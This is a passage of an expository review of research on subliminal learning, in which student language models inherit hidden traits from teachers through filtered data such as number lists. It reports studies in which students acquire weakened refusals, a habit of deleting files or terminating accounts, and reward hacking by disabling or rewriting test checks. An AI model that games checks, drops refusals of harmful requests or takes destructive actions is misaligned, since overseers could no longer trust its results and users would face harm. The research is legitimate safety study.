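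In practice, reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, which weakens the guarantee. For a GRPO step in the maze, the theorem covers only a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the moves in those rollouts, including pointless detours in successful walks. If a student imitated the teacher only in another maze, its parameters would still move in a direction that doesn't lower the sum, and it could learn to prefer the detours as well as the useful turns.

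Cloud and colleagues also warn that a model that has learned to exploit flaws in its reward could pass this habit on through reasoning that looks harmless. Their experiments don't test this prediction, because they gave their teachers traits by prompting and supervised fine-tuning. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter pair would be a reasonable place to start testing it. An experimenter could have the reward-trained model write number lists, train a copy of the base model on them, and compare this student's mathematics answers with those of a student trained on the base model's own lists. Accuracy may be too hard to transmit, but the length or layout of the answers might shift.

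The theorem does not apply to DeepSeek-R1's released students, because they started from Qwen and Llama models rather than from DeepSeek-V3-Base. They learned R1's way of reasoning from text that explicitly showed it. Cloud and colleagues' tests across base models suggest that the students would have learned little else from hidden signals in that text.

**A particular trait may not transfer.** In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this with ordinary image classifiers and simulated quantum ones. They trained a network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then made the teacher by training it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped and the digit labels still correct. The student started from the original network and copied only the teacher's outputs for digits. They tested whether the student would start confusing trousers with sandals.

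A student network with a single hidden layer of four units confused trousers and sandals at about 41% of its teacher's rate, on average. Students with wider hidden layers learned less of the confusion, and small convolutional networks, which process an image in local patches, learned almost none. In all of these pairs, the student and teacher started from the same weights. In the convolutional networks, the part of the teacher's change that appeared in the digit outputs had almost nothing to do with trousers and sandals. Similarly, the trained output in the two-weight example was a poor guide to the hidden trait.

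**The theorem alone doesn't cover long training.** A reward-trained language model may take thousands of steps, and its student may take thousands more. The Jacobian changes as the weights change, so the student's later steps no longer have the form used in the proof. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that the symmetric expression that guarantees a non-negative inner product is only one part of the longer calculation. The remaining terms can help or hinder the student.

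Experiments must then test whether the student keeps moving towards the teacher. Cloud and colleagues gave an example with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The teacher learned to classify digits, but its network also had extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to copy only the extra outputs, without training on any pictures of digits. It still learned to classify digits.

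Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with three extra outputs and pictures of random noise. Over 100 runs, students classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly, with a range of 26% to 76%, where guessing would give 10%. At each of roughly 300 steps, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would best improve imitation with the one that would best improve digit classification. The two were positively aligned on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075, an angle of more than 89°.

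They then removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit classification. Accuracy dropped to 10%, while the student copied the extra outputs about as well as before. So in this small network, a slight alignment that lasted through training caused nearly all of the transfer. A trainer could not easily protect a real student this way, because they would need to know the trait and have data that measure it.

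Transfer also depends on how far the teacher has moved from the starting weights. In Zhang and Chen's version of the MNIST experiment, students improved at first as this distance grew, since the teachers had more to pass on. Beyond some point the students got worse, although the teachers were still good. The sparsity studies found that reinforcement learning often changes weights very little, which should keep the approximation in the proof more accurate but also leaves a weaker signal to copy.

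The theorem applies even more loosely to large language models, whose students are rarely trained with plain gradient descent. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), transmission occurred with the adaptive optimizer Adam but not with plain gradient descent. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is typically absent when all the weights can change freely. The theorem helps explain hidden transmission, but it could not have predicted the 60% figure for owls.

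### Hidden traits in a student that learns from reward

A hidden trait from another model doesn't prove that a student learned by imitation, either. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students with GRPO to write lists of numbers or invented words. The reward came from a judge, usually a copy of the student's base model with a preference for one animal. The judge wrote no text for the student to copy and only scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text.

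Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student's lists failed a validity check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one. The shifts were small. For scale, a shift of 0.035 on their measure changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%.

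The judge's score is close to the one a teacher gives in on-policy distillation, except that the student's own log-probability isn't subtracted. A reward based only on correct answers would leave much less room for a judge's preferences. But many developers now use language models as judges, and a student trained that way could share hidden traits with its judge even if it never had a teacher.

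## Why hidden transmission happens and when it fails

The theorem about shared starting weights describes the direction of a student's first small training step. It doesn't explain what in a list of numbers carries a preference for owls, or what changes inside the student when it acquires one. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which overlap but are mostly compatible because each deals mainly with a different stage: how a preference changes the teacher's numbers, which of those numbers matter, what the student learns from them, and how the effect builds up during training.

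### Entangled tokens

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but its hidden state has only a few thousand coordinates. It can't give every token an independent direction, so raising the probability of one token also raises that of some unrelated ones. Zur, Loftus and colleagues call such tokens *entangled* in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. On their account, the system prompt makes "owl" more likely even while the teacher writes numbers, and this makes an entangled number such as "087" more likely too. The student learns to write "087" more often, which raises its probability of "owl".

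Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and each token's raw score is the inner product of the hidden state with a fixed direction for that token. The directions are (1, 0) for "owl", (0.3, 0.9) for "087" and (−0.1, 1) for "412". A prompt that moves the hidden state by 2 along the first coordinate raises the score of "owl" by 2 and that of "087" by 0.6, and lowers that of "412" by 0.2. The odds of "087" over "412" therefore grow by a factor of $e^{0.8}\approx2.2$. A student that learns to favour "087" over "412" moves its hidden state in the direction (0.4, −0.1), the difference between the two tokens' directions, which also raises the score of "owl".

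Zur and colleagues tested the link in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without training. When they told the model that it loved the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. Similar prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists worked for 7. However, a prompt can work through an association that training doesn't use. In a test with training, they let a GPT-4.1 nano teacher write only tokens with a probability above 5%, which should exclude most entangled numbers. The student's rate of choosing owls fell from 60% to about 28%, still well above the control student's 12% in the original experiment.

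### Tokens on which biased teachers disagree

Schrodi, Kempf, Barez and Brox presented stronger evidence against this explanation at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that they removed the entangled tokens from the training data and the preference still passed to the student. Hadley and Gultepe add that, in the same work, transmission didn't depend on random sampling either. A teacher that always writes its most probable token can't add an unlikely "087" to the data by chance.

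Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, which occur where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. After "285, 574", for example, an owl-loving teacher might write "384" and a cat-loving one "391". If each teacher always writes its most probable token, their datasets are nearly identical apart from these positions. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and reports that excluding divergence tokens from the student's loss largely suppressed transmission.

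They also tested it independently on Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using three animals for each. They compared students that learned only from divergence tokens with students that learned only from other tokens. Splitting the tokens this way separated strong from weak transmission better overall than three methods that estimate each token's influence from gradients. In one Qwen case, though, the 10% of tokens with the highest estimated influence transmitted a preference for dogs as well as the whole dataset did. They included only a fifth of the divergence tokens, so a student evidently doesn't need all of those to pick up the preference.

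This account locates the signal in the data, but it doesn't explain why a student that learns to write "384" instead of "391" also comes to prefer owls.

### One vector added to the activations

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers an explanation. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's hidden state to shift its behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. The paper argues that a system prompt acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. The researchers measured both:

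$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],\qquad v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer, $x$ is a request for numbers, $s$ is the system prompt, and "ref" is the reference model the student starts from. The teacher's vector measures the effect of the prompt, and the student's measures the effect of training. The two vectors became closely aligned during training. For a student trained on neutral number lists, the alignment stayed at about 0.1, where 1 is perfect.

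Alignment alone could be a side effect, so the researchers intervened on both vectors. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers under the cat prompt, students trained on those numbers acquired almost no preference. When they added $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to a model without the prompt, its numbers transmitted the preference. In a trained student, undoing the change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Much of the behaviour is still unexplained, and the claim has been softened to reflect this. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect to a single vector, whereas the longer version says "primarily".

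The account also explains why the student needs the teacher's base model. Adding a vector for cats has effects related to cats, which the filters remove from the data, and arbitrary side effects on the choice of numbers, which the filters don't remove. A student with the same weights can reproduce these side effects by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In another model, a vector for cats has different side effects. Consistent with this, Qwen's number lists became more predictable to Qwen when it was steered with its own vectors, but less predictable to OLMo when OLMo was steered with its own.

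A further prediction, that traits which are easier to induce by steering pass more readily to students, has held up less well. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, preferences that steering could easily induce also tended to pass to students, with a correlation of 0.75. Steering and transmission both failed for four animals, including frogs and rabbits. Yet Feng and colleagues transmitted preferences for frogs and rabbits strongly in the same model after they adjusted the training settings. They counted mentions of the animal in everyday answers rather than one-word favourites, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a failure to steer doesn't show that a trait can't pass to a student.

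### Many weak pushes in one direction

Any single list of numbers says very little about the teacher's preference, so the student's vector has to grow out of many small updates. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, describe this process. For an answer $r$ to a request $p$, they define the *preference gap*

$$G(p,r)=\log P(r\mid s_{\text{biased}},p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r\mid s_k,p),$$

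where $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are neutral system prompts. A positive gap means that the biased prompt makes the answer more likely. Averaged over the biased teacher's own answers, the gap equals the mean KL divergence between its biased and neutral distributions, so it can't be negative.

In the earlier example of an owl prompt that makes each number 10% more or less likely, each number's gap is either $\ln1.1\approx+0.095$ or $\ln0.9\approx-0.105$. The average gap is +0.005, about a twentieth of the typical fluctuation. Over 100,000 numbers, the gaps add up to about 500, while independent fluctuations add up to about 32.

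Liu and colleagues write the student's total movement towards the trait as $S_T+N_T$, where $S_T$ is the accumulated contribution of the gaps and $N_T$ is everything else. They prove that the student moves towards the trait if $S_T > |N_T|$. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and whether the condition holds in a real model has to be tested empirically.

In Qwen and Llama models, the gap of a single example correlated only weakly with the movement from training on it (0.05 to 0.27). After 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the later ones come from ten groups of examples, and averaging within groups raises a correlation by removing noise. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention, in which they added a penalty whenever the student's measured movement along the trait direction left a narrow band.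 Malicious answers from students of a misaligned teacher fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The method only works for traits the trainer already knows to look for.

The drift account fits well with the steering-vector account, since the vector the student learns could be the direction in which it drifts. When Liu and colleagues sorted the training data by preference gap, the effect depended on the model. Qwen students trained on the high-gap data acquired much more of the trait than those trained on the low-gap data, while the differences in Llama were small.

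### Students inherit more than the preference

Hadley and Gultepe accept the steering-vector account only for teachers that were themselves steered. They gave Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B teachers a preference for an animal with either a system prompt or a steering vector, and both kinds of teacher passed the preference on. The students of steered teachers learned something very close to the teacher's vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had applied it. The students of prompted teachers had no such peak, although they acquired the preference at least as strongly.

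The disagreement may come partly from how the two groups measured their vectors. Hadley and Gultepe's cat vector is the difference between the hidden state after "Tell me about cats" and the average for 55 animals. The other group measured the effect of the cat prompt on requests for numbers. A student could match one vector and not the other. But Hadley and Gultepe also froze the model and trained a single vector on the number lists, without specifying its direction. Training this vector transmitted the preference from steered teachers, but not reliably from prompted ones. The question remains open because they tested only one layer per model and the groups mostly used different models.

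Hadley and Gultepe also asked whether the link between animals and numbers comes from their meaning. For example, a cat-loving teacher might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If so, adding random noise to the weights should blur the association and weaken transmission. Instead, when they added the same noise to teacher and student, transmission became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections carry the signal. A useful control would be to give teacher and student different noise, which should remove the increase if the two models need to share those connections.

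A student can inherit traces of an intervention on its teacher, which can mislead anyone trying to infer the student's history. In Gemma, the students of steered and prompted teachers had the same training settings, and all learned from number lists by imitation. An examiner who found a cat vector at layer 14 of one student might conclude that someone had edited that student, when the teacher was the one edited. If reward training leaves a similar trace, a diagnostic could find it in a student that never received a reward.

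Nobody has yet shown that a single steering vector explains hidden transmission from teachers trained by reinforcement learning. Steering and prompting leave the teacher's weights unchanged and don't use a reward. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* includes one test with a fine-tuned teacher, in which a single vector again explained most of the effect, but that teacher hadn't learned from reward either. An experimenter could test this by installing the same preference in one teacher by reward and in another by imitation, checking that they behave alike, and comparing their students' activations.

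### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Most of these experiments used a shortcut for fine-tuning called *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). Instead of changing a weight matrix $W_0$ directly, the trainer freezes it and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The *rank* $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. A 3,584 × 3,584 matrix has about 12.8 million entries, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 57,344. The adapter can change the matrix in at most eight independent directions, whereas *full fine-tuning* can change every entry freely.

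*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that hidden transmission is a by-product of LoRA. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number lists per teacher and varied the LoRA rank. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
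| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 29.3 |

Transmission tended to be strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. A rank-64 student trained under Qwen's standard system prompt named owls 21.4% of the time under that prompt, but 1.6% under a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching it off only at that word removed most of the effect.

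Feng and colleagues found that the comparison of ranks was flawed because every rank had the same learning rate. An entry of $BA$ is a sum of $r$ products, so a low-rank adapter tends to need a higher learning rate to change the model as much. They reproduced the hump with a shared learning rate, but when they chose the best rate for each rank, the hump vanished and the lowest ranks transmitted most. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

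Fully fine-tuned students did acquire a strong preference for cats when they were trained on 500,000 different lists, and with a million lists a student of an owl-loving teacher named owls 86% of the time. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 lists, high-rank students still acquired less of the preference than students that had seen 25,800 lists twice. Plain gradient descent, which earlier work had found ineffective, also transmitted the preference with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps.

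Feng and colleagues think that a constrained student can't easily memorise individual lists, so it has to learn the general shift behind them. The effect of penalising the size of the adapter's weights fits this explanation. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists never named cats without a penalty, but did so about 80% of the time with one.

One weakness of this reply is that Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that produced the most transmission. A developer would more likely choose the rate at which the student best predicts held-out training data. With rates chosen that way, transmission still fell with rank for cats and dolphins, but for owls and dogs it was low at every rank. Feng and colleagues also evaluated students under the system prompt used in training, so their results don't address the finding that the effect can vanish under a different prompt.

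"Artifact" is too strong a word, though, because transmission also occurs without adapters. The small image networks in the original digit experiment and in Kitkana and Arora's repetition of it acquired their teachers' abilities without them. According to Feng and colleagues, *Subliminal Steering* found transmission under full fine-tuning from only 10,000 lists when a steering vector had created the teacher's preference, and they confirmed this themselves. The original results for GPT-4.1 nano don't show whether adapters are necessary, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, with a prompted teacher and a few tens of thousands of number lists, the effect is strong with an adapter and almost absent without one.

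Differences in the amount of data may also explain conflicting results on Llama-3.1-8B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found almost no transmission in this model, while Hadley and Gultepe's prompted teachers raised their students' preferences to nearly 100%. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists and about eleven times as many training steps.

### How much of a trait passes to the student

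Rates such as 60% for owls are hard to compare across experiments, since teachers differ in how strongly they show the trait. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, divide the change in the student by the change in the teacher:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{student of steered teacher}-\text{student of unsteered teacher}}{\text{steered teacher}-\text{unsteered teacher}}.$$

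Each term is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the model answered unsafely. A $\tau$ of 0 means that nothing passed from the teacher to the student, and a $\tau$ of 1 means that the student changed as much as the teacher.

The trait was a weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests. König and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against refusal at several strengths and had them answer up to 1,000 harmless questions. They then used rank-16 adapters to train students on the answers, with each student using the same model as its teacher. Without steering, the Llama teacher gave unsafe answers to 1% of harmful requests, and its student did so for 2%. For Qwen, the figures were 4% and 6%.

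| Steering strength | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama $\tau$ | Qwen $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama students changed little until their teacher had lost almost all of its refusals, while Qwen students changed steadily. With only 100 requests per model, small differences are mostly noise. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers were degenerate, so 0.25 is a more reliable figure for Llama than 0.32.

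The ratios may reflect more than hidden transmission. The training answers were ordinary English, and König and colleagues filtered out broken responses but not changes of tone. A teacher steered against refusal might give fewer warnings or agree more readily, and a student could learn that style from the text. Training a student with a different base model on the same answers would help separate hidden transmission from style learned this way.

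### Transfer between model families

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that hidden preferences can pass between unrelated models. They told a teacher model to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it give short answers to everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They discarded answers that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. A language model that knew about the attack then rated each remaining answer three times, and they excluded any answer it rated suspicious even once.

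The preference still passed from a Gemma-3 teacher to GPT-4.1 and OLMo-2 students. In further tests with a Gemma-3 teacher, the students named the target as their favourite at these rates:

| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Students of teachers without the preference never named either. The newer Gemma student was the most closely related to the teacher but wasn't consistently the most affected, which is hard to explain if transmission relies on similar weights.

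Another possible explanation is that the answers contain clues that any model that knows British English can pick up. When Draganov and colleagues applied a further filter to the pro-UK data, it caught a list of party supplies that included "Bin liners" and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful". Open-ended questions also had a stronger effect. After training on 5,000 answers to such questions, the student named Catholicism in more than half of its responses, compared with fewer than 20% for questions that left the teacher less freedom.

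Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" in about one in 200 answers in the Catholicism data. A different language model, given the original filtering instructions, rejected about half of those answers and 2% of the rest. When the researchers generated new data and filtered it with this stricter model, a student with a rank-1 adapter named Catholicism about half as often. Subtle but readable clues therefore probably explain much of the cross-family effect, though perhaps not all of it.

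Phantom transfer and transmission through numbers therefore seem to be mostly different phenomena, although in both, many examples push the student weakly in one direction. Clues such as British idioms push most language models the same way, but accidental links between owls and numbers do so only in models with nearly the same weights. A student that shares the teacher's base model could respond to both kinds of signal at once.

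Traits can sometimes pass between different base models, even through lists of numbers. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a million number lists from a Qwen2.5 teacher that favored cats. Llama named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward. Qwen students trained on the same lists named them in 57–80%. Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between different models than within the same model. The weak transfer might occur because the two models share a few associations between cats and numbers, but neither experiment tested this.

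### Conditions for transmission

Hidden transmission can carry skills and rules as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to count letters in strings of text, and training a student on its answers to unrelated Alpaca instructions improved the student's counting. When Feng and colleagues repeated this, fully fine-tuned students gained about half as much as students with adapters. The group also repeated an experiment with a hidden rule, to answer in French whenever a question contains a woman's name. The rule passed through number lists best at adapter ranks 3 to 8 and not at all with full fine-tuning. More complex traits may need more capacity than a rank-1 adapter provides.

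Transmission depends on the type of data as well as the amount. Li and colleagues found that varied, random inputs transmitted far more than structured ones. In some of the models that *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested, though, adding examples didn't increase transmission.

| Condition | Favours transmission | Weakens or blocks it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Teacher and student share a checkpoint | Different model families, unless the text contains readable clues | Same million number lists: 57–80% in Qwen, a few percent in Llama (Feng and colleagues). Filtered English answers crossed families (Draganov and colleagues) |
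| Adapter type | Low-rank adapters, or penalties on high-rank ones | Full fine-tuning on small datasets | 87% at rank 1 and 3% with full fine-tuning on 25,800 lists, but strong transmission with full fine-tuning on 500,000 (Feng and colleagues) |
| Learning rate | A rate suited to the rank, often a high one | One rate for all ranks, or the rate that best predicts unseen lists | The hump across ranks disappeared after tuning. Owls and dogs passed on weakly at the rates with the lowest loss (Feng and colleagues) |
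| Data source | Many different examples, varied inputs, steered teachers | Repeated examples, loss of the divergence tokens | 40 passes over 10,000 lists fell short of two passes over 25,800 at high ranks (Feng and colleagues). Divergence tokens carried most of the signal in most tests (Weckbecker and colleagues) |
| Trait type | Simple preferences that a steering vector can induce | Some preferences, such as leopards; complex rules at very low rank | Correlation of 0.75 between steering and transmission (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*), with frogs and rabbits as later exceptions (Feng and colleagues) |
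| Prompt at test time | The system prompt used in training | A different system prompt | Owls: 21.4% under the training prompt, 1.6% under another (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*) |

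## Which tendencies students inherit from their teachers and which they do not

Hidden transmission through number lists requires rather special conditions, but a student can also pick up its teacher's habits in more ordinary ways, by copying bad examples that a filter missed or by learning to write what its teacher scores highly. A training-signal diagnostic is meant to find habits created by reward. Most experimenters, however, have given their teachers a habit by prompting or fine-tuning, so the evidence on reward-trained teachers comes from a minority of the studies.

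### A habit of deleting things

A language model can act as an agent by calling tools, such as a command that archives or deletes a file. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an agent could pick up a destructive habit from a teacher's harmless work. To make the teacher, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks for which the correct response was a destructive action, such as deleting a file or terminating an account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, which covered words as mild as "clean" and "prune", and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

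The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that shows unusual login activity. The agent could choose a destructive action or a milder one, such as suspending the account. The original model chose a destructive action first in 1.2% of trials, and the student in 35.5%.

Part of this increase occurs because the student learns to commit to one action immediately, and that action is sometimes destructive. The teacher had learned to write one short line with a single tool call, whereas the original model wrote about 65 words and made three or four calls. To measure this effect, which is not specific to deletion, Dang and colleagues trained two control students. One learned from a teacher fine-tuned on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a *format-matched* teacher, trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format but with a reversible action in place of each destructive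 one.

In another version of the test, the tools really ran. The agent had up to eight turns and could look up a file or a policy before acting.

| Model | Destructive action first, one written plan | Destructive action first, tools running | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
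| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

When the agents could investigate before acting, both control students chose destructive actions about as rarely as the original model. The deletion teacher's student still chose them at a rate 20 points above the format-matched student's, and Dang and colleagues treat that gap as the inherited habit.

The format-matched control isn't neutral, because its teacher had learned the opposite habit, a preference for reversible actions, which students can also inherit. On tasks that required deletion, students of a teacher with this preference chose the reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. This may be ordinary imitation, since the filter didn't remove reversible actions. Even so, the 6.9% baseline for the written plans could be too low. The deletion habit's effect on those plans is between 19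 and 29 points, depending on the control. With the tools running, the two controls agree, so the choice of control hardly matters.

The effect varied widely between runs. Three students trained with different random seeds chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. A language model that audited the filtered plans removed only one that the filter patterns had missed, a call to purge records. Retraining without that plan raised the least destructive student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%, although cleaner data would be expected to lower it.

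It isn't clear what in the plans carried the habit. On average, the actions in the deletion teacher's remaining plans were milder than those in the format-matched teacher's, so a student that copied them literally should have become more cautious. The filter itself may have left a signal, since it kept only 64, 127 and 245 of the 400 plans in the three runs, and the teacher's habit affected which tasks remained. But 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also passed on the habit, even though the filter kept most of their plans.

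A Qwen student of the Llama teacher also became more destructive, rising from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, although one of its three runs ended at 3.6%. This pair had no format-matched control, so the shorter plans could have caused the increase.

The students that inherited the habit of destroying things still nearly always obeyed when a prompt explicitly forbade it. Students of a teacher that had learned to destroy things only after a trigger phrase did not inherit the habit, though the teacher's own habit was fairly weak.

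### When the training data show the habit

Filtering works much better when the habit is visible in the examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. The model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each of several given numbers once and equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the code that checks it, and it can edit both. It can therefore cheat by changing the target or rewriting the check so that every answer passes.

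Researchers collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks, since a successful hack also passes. Students trained to imitate the solutions hardly ever produced hacks, as expected if they imitated the data faithfully.

The habit appeared when the students went on to reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the check. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to hack within 100 steps and hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Neither model learned to hack when it went through reinforcement learning without first imitating o4-mini.

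The GRPO arithmetic may explain why so few examples can matter. If a student hacks 1.2% of the time and the trainer samples eight rollouts per puzzle, about 9% of groups will contain a hack. When the hack is the only rollout in its group that passes, it gets a coefficient of about +2.65, and the seven failed rollouts without the hack get −0.38 each. A model that never produces the hack never gets this reinforcement.

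Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, and some smaller models' hacking rates stayed below 20%. But when Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks, three small models learned to hack, and they started sooner when the data contained more hacks.

When the hacks were removed before imitation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without hacking. In the deletion experiment, by contrast, students acquired the habit even after every visible instance was removed. Filtering was easier here because arithmetic expressions are easy to check. The teacher and students also came from different model families, which makes hidden transmission unlikely.

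The 7B student's method of cheating suggests that it learned the method from o4-mini. The student almost always disabled the check, a trick that o4-mini had also used, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target. The student and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct differ in size, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with the student learning the trick through imitation and using it more often because it was rewarded. Detecting reward hacking in the 7B student would correctly identify reward as its last training signal, but would not reveal the contribution of o4-mini's examples.

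**Honest answers with suspect reasoning.** *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) falls between these two experiments. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that encouraged it to hack coding tests, for example by writing code that handles only the tested cases. They removed the solutions that hacked the tests and trained the model on the remaining 146 without the prompt. Every answer in the training data was honest, but the model hacked more after training.

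In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the researchers report that half of the reasoning texts before those answers still mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The model may have learned to think about the tests, and then acted on such thoughts more often than in the filtered data. One reader suggested training on the answers alone, which would be a good check of this explanation.

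The same data also made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini already hacked often. They hacked less after training, but still more than when the researchers left the encouraging prompt in the training data. Since the effect appeared in other base models, readable reasoning probably caused at least part of it.

A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026), reversed the procedure. The model wrote its answers under a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, and training then paired them with a prompt that permitted it, which reduced hacking. What a student learns evidently depends on both the answer and the prompt that produced it.

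### Learning from a reward-trained teacher's scores

On-policy distillation provides the clearest evidence that students can inherit tendencies that reward produced in their teachers. The teacher only scores what the student writes, so the teacher's solutions never enter the training data.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* tested whether the teacher must be able to solve the practice problems. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. The student started from that same distilled model, so it shared JustRL-1.5B's starting weights. A second teacher, DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, was larger but had no further reinforcement learning. The researchers built one set of 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved and another of 7,000 that both had failed, then repeated this with a pair of Qwen3 teachers.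 The table gives the change in the student's average score, in percentage points, on six mathematics competitions.

| Student | Teacher | Further reinforcement learning | Problems both teachers failed | Problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Yes | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | No | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | Yes | +13.7 | +13.4 |
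| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | No | +1.2 | +0.2 |

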